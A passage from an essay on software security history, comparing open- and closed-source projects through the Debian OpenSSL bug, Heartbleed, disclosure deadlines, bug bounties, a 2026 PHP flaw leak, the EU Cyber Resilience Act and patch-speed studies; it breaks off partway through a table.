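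Kurt Roeckx, who maintained Debian's copy, traced the warnings to two lines of code. On 1 May he asked on an OpenSSL mailing list what people thought of removing them, and said he did not know what effect this would have. Ulf Möller, who wrote from an OpenSSL address, replied, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." One line was unnecessary, but the other put all the unpredictable data into the pool (Cox, 2008, *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*).

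Debian released the edited version in September 2006. From then on, the only thing that varied much between one key and the next was the process ID, the number Linux gives each running program, which at the time ran from 1 to 32,767. Three types of processor stored the number differently, so the Debian Wiki counts

32,767 × 3 = 98,301

possible streams of random numbers. Yilek and colleagues allowed for one more process ID and for three ways in which a file in the user's folder could affect the result, and so generated

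32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912

keys of each length. That is about 2^18, whereas breaking a sound key of the most common length should have taken around 2^80 steps. An attacker could make the whole list in hours or days, then look up any server's public key to find the private one. Users were also likely to share keys by accident. If process IDs were evenly spread, a group of about 215 people with the same type of machine and key would more likely than not include two with identical keys.

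Nobody reported the Debian OpenSSL bug for twenty months, although the edit that caused it was public. Each stream of numbers looked random on its own, so it would have passed ordinary tests. Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, found the flaw by accident when he needed many prime numbers and kept getting duplicates. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is an account by someone who had come across it nearly a year before Bello but did not report it.

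Debian announced the fix on 13 May 2008 (Weimer, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, 2008). The corrected code had appeared in a public repository five or six days before, which gave any attacker watching it a head start (Edge, *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, 2008). Installing the fix did not replace existing weak keys. Yilek and colleagues found weak keys on 751 of the about 50,000 servers they checked daily, and 30 per cent of the servers that were vulnerable at the start still were almost six months later. Some certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for a server's identity, kept approving weak keys.

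OpenSSL's developers and Debian blamed each other. Ben Laurie of OpenSSL said Roeckx had asked on the wrong mailing list, but OpenSSL's website described that list as the one for discussing the library's development. Edge could not find the address Laurie recommended anywhere in OpenSSL's documentation. The freedom to change code without its authors' agreement would later help Fedora's MongoDB users, but here it let Debian ship a change that OpenSSL's reviewers would probably have rejected.

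### Heartbleed

On New Year's Eve 2011, OpenSSL's developers added a feature called heartbeat, which lets either end of a connection check that the other is still there. One side sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back. A normal request might contain "hello" and state a length of five.

An attacker could send a single byte and state a length of 65,535, the largest number that fits in the two bytes set aside for it. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the actual one, so it copied 65,535 bytes from memory, starting at the message, and sent them back. Everything after the first byte was whatever lay next in memory, which might include passwords, other users' messages or the server's private key. The attacker could repeat the request and collect a different piece each time. The fix added a check that discards any request whose stated length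 is too long. MongoDB's 2025 flaw, which was nicknamed after this one, also came from relying on a false length.

Heartbleed was worse because OpenSSL turned heartbeat on by default, though few sites used it, and the only way to turn it off was to rebuild OpenSSL without it. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimated that between 24 and 55 per cent of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable when the flaw became public on 7 April 2014. The estimate is a range because many sites had patched before the first scan.

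- For the upper bound, 60 per cent of the encrypted sites still supported heartbeat two days later, and 91 per cent of those ran server software known to be affected, which gives 0.60 × 0.91 = 0.55.
- For the lower bound, 32.6 per cent of sites in an earlier survey supported newer versions of TLS that had arrived in the same OpenSSL release, and 72.7 per cent of those ran affected software, which gives 0.326 × 0.727 = 0.24.

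Netcraft, which surveyed a different set of sites, put the figure lower, at 17.5 per cent of SSL sites, or about half a million certificates. MySQL, PostgreSQL and MongoDB all inherited the flaw. Microsoft's web server and SQL Server did not, because they used Microsoft's own library. A few sites on Microsoft's web server were still exposed because a separate device running OpenSSL handled their encryption.

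Some companies heard about the flaw well before others. Neel Mehta of Google found it on 21 March, and Google patched its own servers the same day. CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many websites, learned of it on 31 March, a day before Google told OpenSSL's developers. Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found the flaw independently on 2 April. Akamai, another large carrier of web traffic, patched on 4 April. Red Hat, Debian and a few other distributors got less than a day's notice, while Ubuntu, Cisco and even Google's Chromium project got none. OpenSSL's volunteers had little control over this, because Google chose whom to tell first and Codenomicon's discovery left less time to warn others.

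Site owners patched quickly but often did not replace their certificates. All but five of the hundred most popular sites were safe within a day. Of the sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, 73 per cent patched within a month, but only about 10 per cent replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14 per cent kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of attacks before the announcement in the network traffic they examined, but the first attempts came less than 24 hours after it.

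### Money, forks and a clean-up

When Heartbleed appeared, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations, had no full-time developers and had almost 1,500 unresolved reports, according to Walden. Marquess had written four months earlier that it also had "dozens" of sponsors, who paid for government certification and the features they wanted. But neither the sponsors nor the large companies that used OpenSSL free of charge were paying for anyone to reread old code.

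Within weeks, the Linux Foundation started the Core Infrastructure Initiative to support open-source projects that the internet depended on. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, an audit and the team's first in-person meeting. Donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014, OpenSSL had fifteen team members, up from two main developers.

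Others replaced OpenSSL with forks, which are separate versions developed from the same code. The OpenBSD project started LibreSSL, which focused on security and code quality. Google started BoringSSL for Chrome and Android. Both projects began by deleting old algorithms and support for obsolete computers.

Walden measured what happened to OpenSSL itself by comparing its trends before and after the work began. Changes to the code rose from about 46 a month to about 169, and the number of people contributing each month from 7 to 21. The clean-up that began in February 2015 cut the code by nearly 11 per cent. The project began to require review of every change, and tests rose from 42 to 152. The record of reported vulnerabilities shows how little anyone had been looking before:

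| | Before Heartbleed | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported | 64 | 91 | 22 |
| Per year | 4.0 | 30.3 | 7.3 |
| Average severity out of ten | 5.63 | 5.25 | 4.18 |

Only five of the 91 vulnerabilities in the middle column were in code written after Heartbleed. A count of known vulnerabilities would have made OpenSSL look safest in the years when it was most neglected. The last column is less of an improvement than it seems, because the four years before Heartbleed also averaged seven vulnerabilities a year, though those were more severe. Walden studied only OpenSSL and did not compare it with a similar project that received no money, so the figures cannot separate the effect of funding from the effects of publicity or two new rivals.

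### Apple and Microsoft in the same year

In February 2014 Apple fixed a flaw in Secure Transport, its own TLS library. A repeated line, "goto fail", made the program skip the last step in checking a server's signature, so someone on the same wireless network could impersonate a bank or an email service. The flaw had been on iPhones since 2012. Apple fixed iPhones on 21 February and Macs four days later. Between the two fixes, outsiders found the exact line because Apple published the library's source code. Apple developed the library alone and had plenty of money, but it missed a mistake that a simple test with a bad signature would have exposed.

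In November 2014, Microsoft patched a flaw in SChannel that could let an attacker run code on a Windows server by sending it specially made messages. This was potentially worse than Heartbleed, which only let attackers read memory. SChannel was closed source and had been through Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle. GnuTLS and NSS, two other open libraries, also had serious flaws that year in how they checked certificates or signatures. Every major TLS library therefore had a serious flaw in 2014, whether its code was open or closed and whether or not its developers had money.

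In 2019, Microsoft published the source code of SymCrypt, the library that does most of the cryptographic work in Windows. This let outsiders inspect the code, though Microsoft still decides what goes into it. Open-source rivals may have led customers to expect this, but Microsoft has made no statement that would show it.

### Old flaws and new algorithms

Heartbleed was about two years old when researchers found it, but OpenSSL contained far older flaws. In 2024 Google's AI-assisted testing found one that had probably been there for two decades. In January 2026 OpenSSL fixed twelve vulnerabilities, all found by the AI system of AISLE, a security startup. The project rated one as high severity and most of the others as low. At least one came from SSLeay, so it had gone unnoticed despite the code being public, the Heartbleed clean-up and two paid audits. The age of these flaws suggests that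 people had never read much of the code closely, even after the funding arrived.

In the same period the libraries had to replace some of their basic methods. A large enough quantum computer would break the techniques that TLS uses to agree on keys, and an attacker can record traffic now to decrypt later. Google turned on an early version of a post-quantum algorithm, designed to resist such a computer, in desktop Chrome in April 2024, using BoringSSL. NIST published its first standards for these algorithms that August. OpenSSL followed Chrome a year later with version 3.5, which combines an old and a new method by default so that a weakness in one does not expose the connection. Apple turned on a similar combination for web connections in September 2025, and Microsoft made the new algorithms generally available to Windows programs that November. The open libraries were ahead of the closed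 systems, but Google led because it controlled the browser, its own library and many of the servers at the other end.

### Was money the problem?

Lack of money explains much of what went wrong at OpenSSL, but it explains the slow discovery of flaws better than the flaws themselves. Apple and Microsoft could afford reviewers and still shipped serious mistakes. A small team is more likely to miss a mistake and far less likely to go back and look for it. Lack of money only partly explains Debian's flaw. Möller answered a question without examining the code closely, as busy volunteers do, but Roeckx never sent the finished change to OpenSSL for review, which would have taken almost no time or money.

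The Dual EC case suggests that security depends on what funding is for as well as how much there is. One of RSA's paying customers apparently paid it to include the weak generator. OpenSSL's sponsors funded certification, which added the same generator to its code and made repairs harder, because any change to a certified version required expensive new testing.

Rivalry with closed vendors had little to do with these lapses. OpenSSL had already won most of its market when developers added heartbeat, and no competitor was threatening to take its users by shipping that feature first. Its situation was more like Internet Explorer's after Netscape's defeat, because users had no convenient alternative. But Microsoft disbanded an existing browser team, whereas the companies that relied on OpenSSL had never paid for a proper team.

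## Who set the rules for disclosing flaws?

Google could choose who heard about Heartbleed first because no law governed the decision. Since the early 1990s, vendors and the people who found flaws had relied on custom to decide how to disclose them. These customs usually followed public disputes, in which open-source developers argued on both sides.

### From secrecy to deadlines

The American government set up the CERT Coordination Center after a worm disabled thousands of computers in November 1988. For its first twelve years the centre passed reports to vendors and usually published nothing until they had a fix, which could take months. Administrators tired of waiting began to share details of flaws on Bugtraq, an email list that Scott Chasin started in November 1993. Many posts included a working attack. These attacks let readers test their own machines and made it hard for vendors to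 deny the problem, but they also gave any criminal who subscribed a way to break in.

Subscribers to the Bugtraq mailing list published flaws in commercial Unix, Windows and free software alike, and could embarrass a vendor whether or not it faced a rival product. Open source did make full disclosure easier to defend, because a reader with the source code could repair a flaw the same day, whereas a closed vendor's customer could only switch the program off and wait for a fix.

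The compromise was to give vendors a deadline. In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave vendors five working days to answer a report before the finder went public. That October CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a fix.

Microsoft wanted fewer details of flaws published. In October 2001, weeks after the Nimda worm, the manager of its security response centre, Scott Culp, wrote an essay calling for an end to "information anarchy", by which he meant publishing step-by-step instructions for attacks. He argued that such instructions had helped people write that year's worms, including two that spread on Linux. Critics replied that vendors had ignored flaws until somebody published them. Microsoft then formed a group with Oracle and several security firms, and by 2003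 even Microsoft accepted that vendors should work to a timetable. The group's guidelines that year suggested 30 days for writing a fix and another 30 before finders released the details.

The next push came from Google, a competitor. In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it to Microsoft, which he said would not commit to a fix within 60 days. In July Google asked all vendors to fix serious flaws within 60 days. The same week Microsoft replaced the term "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible, with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure".

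In 2014 Google founded Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in other companies' products as well as its own, and gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before the team published it. The following January the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, though Microsoft had asked it to wait. A month later it added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a fix on the way. Since 2021 it has held back the technical details for 30 days after a fix that arrives on time, so that users have time to install the fix. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it names the product within a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. The trial is meant to help vendors that build on other people's code, because they often learn late that a fix is coming.

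| Who set the limit | What it was | Year | Time before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Government-funded coordinator | 2000 | 45 days |
| Organization for Internet Safety | Microsoft, Oracle and security firms | 2003 | About 30 days for a fix, then 30 more for details |
| Zero Day Initiative | Broker that buys flaws | 2010 | Six months, later 120 days |
| Linux distributors' private list | Open-source projects and companies | 2011 | About two weeks at most |
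| Google Project Zero | Team inside a rival vendor | 2014 | 90 days |

The distributors' limit, which closed vendors did not copy, is the shortest, but it applies only to flaws reported to their list and assumes a fix is nearly ready.

### Embargoes among open-source projects

An embargo is an agreement to say nothing about a flaw until a set date. For years Linux distributors shared unpublished flaws on a private email list called vendor-sec so they could all release fixes on the same day. In March 2011 the list's administrator announced that an intruder had broken into the server and might have been reading its messages. The intruder then wrecked the machine, and the list closed. Its successor encrypts messages and limits embargoes to two weeks.

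OpenBSD's developers preferred to publish a fix as soon as they had one, and they stayed off the distributors' lists. As a result, they lost advance notice. In 2017 the Belgian researcher Mathy Vanhoef told vendors about a flaw in the encryption of Wi-Fi networks and reluctantly let OpenBSD fix it early. The fix was in OpenBSD's public code for nearly seven weeks before the announcement, so an attacker could have worked out what it was for. Vanhoef said that in future OpenBSD would be notified later than others. The project did not always follow its own principle. In June 2002 Theo de Raadt told users of OpenSSH to switch on a protective setting because of a flaw he would not yet describe.

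Few other open-source projects followed OpenBSD. PostgreSQL, MariaDB and OpenSSL all came to use embargoes for security flaws, even though their source code was public.

The Linux kernel's developers broke with custom in a different way. CVE, a public catalogue begun in 1999, gives each known flaw a number that customers use to track what they need to patch. The kernel's developers had long declined to say which of their fixes concerned security, arguing that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable. Distributors and researchers requested numbers for the security fixes they noticed. In February 2024 the kernel project took over the numbering. It now numbers nearly every fix that might affect security, and numbers a flaw only after a fix exists.

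The Linux kernel's total rose from a few hundred CVE numbers a year to several thousand, mostly because of how the kernel assigns them. Microsoft and Apple still number only the flaws they judge to be security problems, so CVE counts became an even worse way to compare Linux with Windows. The kernel's method discloses more, but customers have to work out which entries affect them.

### Who paid first?

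Bug bounties are easier to trace than deadlines because the people who started them have explained where they got the idea. *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* (Fisher, 2021) draws on interviews with several of them. In an early forerunner, the software company Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle in 1983 to anyone who found a bug in its operating system. The first security bounty came from a closed-source incumbent. In 1995 Netscape, whose browser led the market, offered cash and merchandise for security flaws in a test version of Navigator 2.0.

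Mozilla, which inherited Netscape's code, revived the idea. On 2 August 2004 the Mozilla Foundation (2004) promised $500 for each critical flaw. Linspire, a Linux company, and the entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth provided the initial funding. Mozilla's president, Mitchell Baker, said that "recent events" showed the need for such a commitment. She did not name the events, but criminals had been exploiting Internet Explorer's security zones that June. Firefox 1.0 was three months away, so the bounty probably served as advertising too.

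The offer was awkward for a project that ran on unpaid work. Lucas Adamski, who directed Mozilla's security engineering, told Fisher that people asked why someone who found a flaw should be paid when someone who wrote a feature was not. He answered that a black market already existed for flaws but not for features.

Legal buyers of flaws also came before Mozilla. In 2002 the security company iDefense began buying flaws from independent researchers. It reported each one to the vendor and gave its customers early notice. Pedram Amini, the first person iDefense hired to check submissions, recalled that its founders searched the mailing lists Bugtraq and Full Disclosure for people to invite. A second broker, the Zero Day Initiative, opened in 2005.

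Google launched its bounty for Chromium in January 2010. Chris Evans, who led Chrome's security, told Fisher (2021) for *Uprising in the Valley* that such programmes were then very uncommon but "certainly not a new idea", and named Netscape and Mozilla as precedents. Google's own talks on the subject started from an even earlier example, the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who has paid readers for finding mistakes in his books since 1981 or before. Evans met no opposition inside Google, and said the main difficulty was getting a large corporation to pay individuals.

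Google's first reward was $500, the same amount Mozilla had been paying. *Google Bug Bounty Increases Security for Us All* (eWeek, 2013) reports that the researcher donated it to earthquake relief in Haiti and that Google raised the amount to $1,337. The two browser makers then competed on rewards. LinuxSecurity carried a report that Mozilla had raised its maximum to $3,000 and that Google matched it a few weeks later. Google began paying for flaws in its websites that November, and Mozilla did the same in December.

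In six years, about 80 people had reported some 120 flaws to Mozilla's programme, and between 10 and 15 per cent of the serious ones came from people who wanted no money. At $500 each, 120 flaws would have cost $60,000. Google's programme paid more than $2 million for over 2,000 reports in its first three years, or roughly $1,000 a report. Some of those flaws were in WebKit, which Safari also used, so Apple got the fixes even though it had no bounty.

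Facebook copied Google's programme. Alex Rice, who worked on security at Facebook, told Fisher that in the previous year the company had hired outside testers for 52 tests, which found about 80 flaws in total. After Google's programme appeared, Rice had one lunch with Evans and launched Facebook's own on a Friday in 2011. By Monday morning, researchers had sent in about 300 confirmed flaws.

### What moved Microsoft

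Microsoft held out longest against paying for vulnerability information. Katie Moussouris, a security strategist there, recalled that in 2008 the executive in charge of security response told the press that Microsoft would never pay for it as long as he worked there. She wanted the company to pay, and now had to persuade it to reverse a public position.

Meanwhile, researchers were becoming less willing to work for free. In 2007 the organiser of a security conference, angry that Apple's lawyers had silenced one of his speakers, offered a MacBook to the first person who could break into it. The Zero Day Initiative added $10,000 for the flaw, and the contest, Pwn2Own, became an annual event. Vendors began to time their patches for just before it. One winner, Charlie Miller, had a second attack on Safari that the rules did not let him use. He kept it secret and won with it a year later. In 2009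 Miller and two colleagues announced "No More Free Bugs" at the conference.

Moussouris first got Microsoft to pay for defences, and in 2011 its BlueHat Prize offered $200,000 for a new way of blocking attacks. When colleagues asked why $100,000 would not be enough, she replied that the marketing department spent between $100,000 and $200,000 on one party at the big hacker conferences, and they agreed. In June 2013 Microsoft began paying for attacks as well, offering up to $100,000 for a new method of getting past Windows' protections and up to $11,000 for a flaw in the test version of Internet Explorer 11. Brokers mostly bought flaws in finished products, so Microsoft could get flaws in the test version early without outbidding anyone.

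Google, a rival, did put some direct pressure on Microsoft. It once paid $5,000 for a Windows flaw because a researcher had used it as one step in an attack on Chrome. Evans showed this to Moussouris as a favour, and she was baffled. But by her account the payment helped only after Microsoft's own bounties had begun, when she used it to obtain $100,000 for the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that paid for flaws found in widely used software, including PHP and OpenSSL. She said she had talked to the people running the other companies' programmes, but "none of them could help me", because none had a problem like Microsoft's.

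The testimony therefore supports a chain of influence that began with a closed product and ran from Mozilla to Google, then from Google to Facebook. Mozilla paid people who reported flaws during six years when few other vendors would, and showed that a vendor could do so without encouraging blackmail. Microsoft followed nine years after Mozilla, but more because of an employee's persistence and the brokers who were buying flaws in its products than because of Mozilla's example. Brokers would probably have forced vendors to pay eventually even without Mozilla. Neither Evans nor Rice gave open source as a reason for starting a bounty, though it mattered to Mozilla, which depended on outsiders because it had so few staff.

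### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An embargo works only if nobody else finds the flaw or hears of it before the agreed date. Brokers had early evidence that this was risky to assume. Amini remembered three researchers in different parts of the world submitting the same flaw at around the same time, each having found it differently. AI tools have made such duplicate discoveries more likely, as PHP's maintainers found in 2026.

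PHP, an open-source programming language that runs on about 70 per cent of websites, limits the memory that each page request may use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to corrupt memory and run commands on the server, in some common set-ups without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) records that a developer saw the first signs of the flaw in 2024, during work on an outside audit. Nobody then knew how to exploit it. Each of the security team's several possible fixes would break something, and the team worked by consensus, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, called the delay "a structural failure".

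On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under a programme run by OpenAI, reported a working attack. According to the Foundation, OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security firm Wiz sent another way to exploit it on 24 August. The group planned to publish on 22 October, 72 days after the first report, which was longer than CERT/CC's limit but shorter than Project Zero's.

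The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when their CVE numbers began to circulate online. OpenAI's Clint Gibler said in TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) that people everywhere started looking for the flaws themselves. Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake and deleted it, but copies spread. The Foundation brought the release forward by one day. In a public statement reported in Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026), it said it could not go faster because the fix was still being packaged. On the morning of 21 October, the software distributor Chainguard published copies containing the fix more than six hours ahead of everyone else, and its chief executive did not dispute the timing. Any attacker could now study the fix while most owners had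 nothing to install. The British government took more than 30 services offline, and Dutch, German, Belgian and French authorities also shut some of their sites.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, argued that the process had nevertheless worked. Most large hosts had the fix before the public did, and the mass break-ins many people expected did not happen. He attributed this partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. However, InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that Amazon had recorded an attempt to use the flaws four days before the release. The attempt came three days before the numbers leaked, so somebody had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

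It is unclear how much damage followed. Palo Alto Networks reported that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency, then withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how they got in, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). Three days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in an operation that used the flaws. Many servers will also stay vulnerable because the project fixed only version 8.2 and later. Greig cited an estimate by Cisco's researchers that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

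No closed-source rival pushed PHP into delay or secrecy. PHP had few maintainers, and the AI tools that found the flaws were also flooding them with reports. Since July they had published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. They also had to decide, as PostgreSQL's volunteers had in 2013, whether to tell some companies about flaws before the public. Early notice lets a company protect its own customers, but each additional company told increases the risk of a leak.

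### When the law sets the deadline

The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes with fixed deadlines, which start when a manufacturer learns that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives them:

1. Within 24 hours, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
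2. Within 72 hours, it sends general information and a first assessment.
3. Within 14 days of a fix becoming available, it sends a final report.

Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents, with the final report due a month after the 72-hour notice. A single online platform passes each report to ENISA and to the national response teams in the countries where the product is on sale. The manufacturer must warn affected users as well. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

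These deadlines do not replace the 45-day or 90-day customs, because they cover only flaws that attackers are already using. The PHP developers could have kept their August reports private under the Act. It is less clear whether the deadlines would have applied to Amazon's October sighting, because the Act requires reliable evidence that someone has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission, and Amazon saw the attempt on a decoy it runs to attract attackers.

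The Act has separate rules for open source. Volunteers who write code outside any commercial activity have no duties under it. An organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use, as many foundations do, is an "open-source software steward". A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but it is exempt from most of a manufacturer's obligations, and the authorities cannot fine it. It must report exploited flaws only "to the extent that" it is involved in developing the product, as quoted in OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*. It must report severe incidents only when they affect systems it provides for development, such as the servers that store the code.

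The start date for stewards' reporting duty is less clear. ENISA describes it alongside the duty that manufacturers have had since September 2026, but *Art. 24 CRA*, by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives 11 December 2027 as the start date for the whole article on stewards. A foundation that wants to be safe can report now, since the reporting platform is already running.

In 2023, while the law was in draft, about fifty security researchers signed an open letter objecting to early reporting. They warned that governments would collect details of unpatched flaws, which spies might use and thieves might steal. The final text lets a national team delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, which the European Commission has since defined. The PHP leak gives the objection some weight, because a few carefully chosen companies failed to keep information secret for ten weeks.

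From December 2027 the Act will also require manufacturers to follow what was already a custom in open source. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component it uses, whether open or closed source, must report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it writes. Many open-source licences, including Chromium's, never required sharing fixes.

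## Did open-source vendors fix flaws faster than closed ones?

A disclosure deadline limits how long a vendor can wait, but vendors choose when to patch within that limit, and patching slowly is often cheaper for them. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) modelled this decision in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. Arora and Telang also worked on *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, a separate study of shared flaws with its own data.

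In the model, a vendor that learns of a flaw picks t, the number of days until it releases a patch, so as to make this sum as small as possible:

C(t) + λL(t)

C(t) is the cost of writing and testing the patch in t days. It falls as t grows, because hurried work needs more programmers and interrupts other projects. L(t) is what customers lose to attackers while they wait for the patch, and it rises with t. The vendor bears only a share of those losses, λ (lambda), through lost sales, support calls and damage to its reputation.

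An illustration with invented numbers shows what λ does. Suppose the patch costs 900/t and customers lose t, both in thousands of dollars. The vendor then minimises

900/t + λt

and the best choice is t = 30/√λ. A vendor that feels every dollar its customers lose (λ = 1) patches in 30 days. One that feels a quarter of the losses (λ = 1/4) takes 60. The slower vendor saves $15,000 on the patch, while its customers lose another $30,000.

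Publishing the flaw changes the vendor's calculation because it tells attackers where to look. If customers then lose four times as much for each day they wait for a patch, the vendor with λ = 1/4 goes back to patching in 30 days.

In this model, open-source vendors could fix flaws faster or slower than closed ones. Outsiders may send in a finished patch, which lowers C, and developers who run the software themselves feel its failures directly, which raises λ. But a volunteer project has no sales to lose, which lowers λ. The number of rivals may also affect λ.

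The data covered 420 vulnerabilities from 2000 to 2003. One flaw often affects several vendors, so the researchers studied 1,429 pairs of a vulnerability and a vendor. Once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet patched it was about two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1 per cent chance of releasing its patch on any day would have an even chance of releasing it within 69 days. If the daily chance rose to 2.5 per cent, it would have an even chance within about 28 days.

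These data are the best early evidence that open-source vendors released patches faster than closed ones, though shared code may exaggerate the difference. Each flaw affected 3.4 vendors on average. When the flaw is in an open component, one project usually writes the fix and each Linux distributor repackages it, so a single quick repair can count several times.

### How many flaws stayed unpatched

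Schryen measured the share of each product's published flaws that still had no patch on 28 February 2009. This share reflects neglect more than speed, because it treats a flaw patched after a week the same as one patched after a year. The median was 17.6 per cent for the open packages and 30.4 per cent for the closed ones. The gap looks less like a difference between open and closed code when the packages, some of which appear below, are examined individually.

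| Package | Vendor | Source code | Published flaws | Share unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 7 | Microsoft | Closed | 74 | 66% |
| Outlook Express 6 | Microsoft | Closed | 23 | 65% |
| IIS 5 | Microsoft | Closed | 83 | 48% |
| Windows XP | Microsoft | Closed | 297 | 31% |
| Office 2003 | Microsoft | Closed | 99 | 4% |
| Oracle 10g | Oracle | Closed | 63 | 13% |
| Mac OS X | Apple | Closed | 300 | 7% |
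| Apache 2 | Apache | Open | 80 | 26% |
| MySQL 5 | MySQL | Open | 33 | 24% |
| Firefox 2 | Mozilla | Open | 167 | 20% |
| Debian 3.1 | Debian | Open | 207 | 14% |
| PostgreSQL 8 | PostgreSQL | Open | 25 | 12% |
| Thunderbird 1 | Mozilla | Open | 110 | 5% |

Six of the nine closed packages in the sample were Microsoft's. Apple and Oracle left a smaller share of their flaws unpatched than most of the open projects did, so the gap between the open and closed medians comes largely from Microsoft. But Microsoft patched almost every flaw in Office, which fits Schryen's conclusion that policy mattered more than openness. The open projects avoided the worst results, since none left more than about a quarter of its flaws unpatched.

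The flaws Microsoft left unpatched were mostly the milder ones. In Internet Explorer 7, the typical unpatched flaw had a severity score of 5.0 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for the typical patched flaw. Leaving 49 flaws open was therefore less reckless than it sounds, though attackers sometimes combine a mild flaw with another one.

Closed packages also had a larger median share of highly severe flaws, 46 per cent against 30 per cent for open-source ones. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in seventeen, so it narrowly misses the usual one-in-twenty standard for statistical significance.

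Firefox 2 had more published flaws than Internet Explorer 7 but a smaller share left unpatched. Mozilla had fixed 133 published flaws and Microsoft 25, so many of the flaws on Firefox's longer list had already been fixed.

### Counts as advertising

For several years, vendors chose which of these measures to cite. In March 2004 the research firm Forrester compared Windows with four Linux distributions over the twelve months to May 2003. It reported that Microsoft took an average of 25 days to fix a flaw after it became public, while Red Hat and Debian, the fastest of the four distributions, took 57. Microsoft used the report in its "Get the Facts" campaign against Linux.

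Debian, Red Hat, SUSE and Mandrakesoft replied in a joint statement that the average treated every flaw as equally urgent. They said they fixed dangerous flaws quickly and let trivial ones wait, so the trivial ones dominated the average. Forrester also measured each delay from when the flaw became public. If someone who finds a flaw tells Microsoft privately and stays silent until the patch is ready, the delay counts as zero days, however long the company took.

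ScanIT, a Belgian security firm, got the opposite result by counting the days when a browser had a publicly known, unpatched flaw that attackers could exploit over the internet. Internet Explorer had such a flaw on all but seven days of 2004. Mozilla's browsers had one on 56 days, 30 of them because of a flaw that affected only Macs. The journalist Brian Krebs found a similar pattern for 2006, counting only the days when working attack code for an unpatched critical flaw was public. He counted 284 days for versions of Internet Explorer before 7 and nine for Firefox. A single flaw can account for months, so this measure shows more about how a vendor handled its worst case than about how it usually behaved.

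In November 2007 Jeff Jones, a security strategy director at Microsoft, reported that Mozilla had fixed 199 vulnerabilities in Firefox since version 1.0 came out three years earlier, while Microsoft had fixed 87 in Internet Explorer. TechRadar's *IE v Firefox* shows that Firefox also had more high-severity flaws, 75 against 54, although they made up a smaller share of its total. Vaas (2007), in *Microsoft Report on IE Security Draws Mozilla Rebuttal*, reported that Mozilla's chief evangelist, Mike Shaver, compared Jones's argument to saying that Americans have worse teeth than Africans because American dentists fix more of them.

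Mozilla's *Critical Vulnerability in Microsoft Metrics* objected that Jones could count only the flaws Microsoft had announced, mostly ones that outsiders had reported. When Microsoft's own testers or hired reviewers found a flaw, the company usually put the fix in a service pack or a new version without announcing it. Mozilla announced flaws whether they were found internally or reported by outsiders. Mozilla added that customers sometimes waited a year or more for Microsoft's unannounced fixes, during which an attacker might find the same flaw.

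Jones had a reasonable case on some points. A columnist at eWeek pointed out that his total for Microsoft covered every version it still supported, including the ageing Internet Explorer 5.01, while Mozilla dropped each version six months after releasing the next. A commenter on Mozilla's own post said that Mozilla held fixes for critical flaws it had found itself until the next scheduled update, which could take more than two months. Mozilla had marketed Firefox as the safer browser, and Jones said in a later article in Computerwoche that public claims by its chief executive had prompted his count and that Mozilla had never defended them.

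Counts like Jones's make a vendor look safer if it announces fewer flaws. If customers believe such counts, a closed incumbent facing an open rival that publishes everything has a reason to fix flaws without announcing them. Nobody has shown that Microsoft announced fewer flaws because of Firefox, but its staff were clearly willing to use Mozilla's own disclosures against it.

### Patch times under the same deadline

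Google's Project Zero avoids two of these problems, because it knows when it told each vendor about a flaw and gives every vendor the same 90-day deadline. Schoen (2022), who worked on the team, published its figures for 2019 to 2021. The table covers flaws that the vendor eventually fixed.

| Vendor | Flaws fixed | Average days to fix | Fixed within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25 | 25 | 96% |
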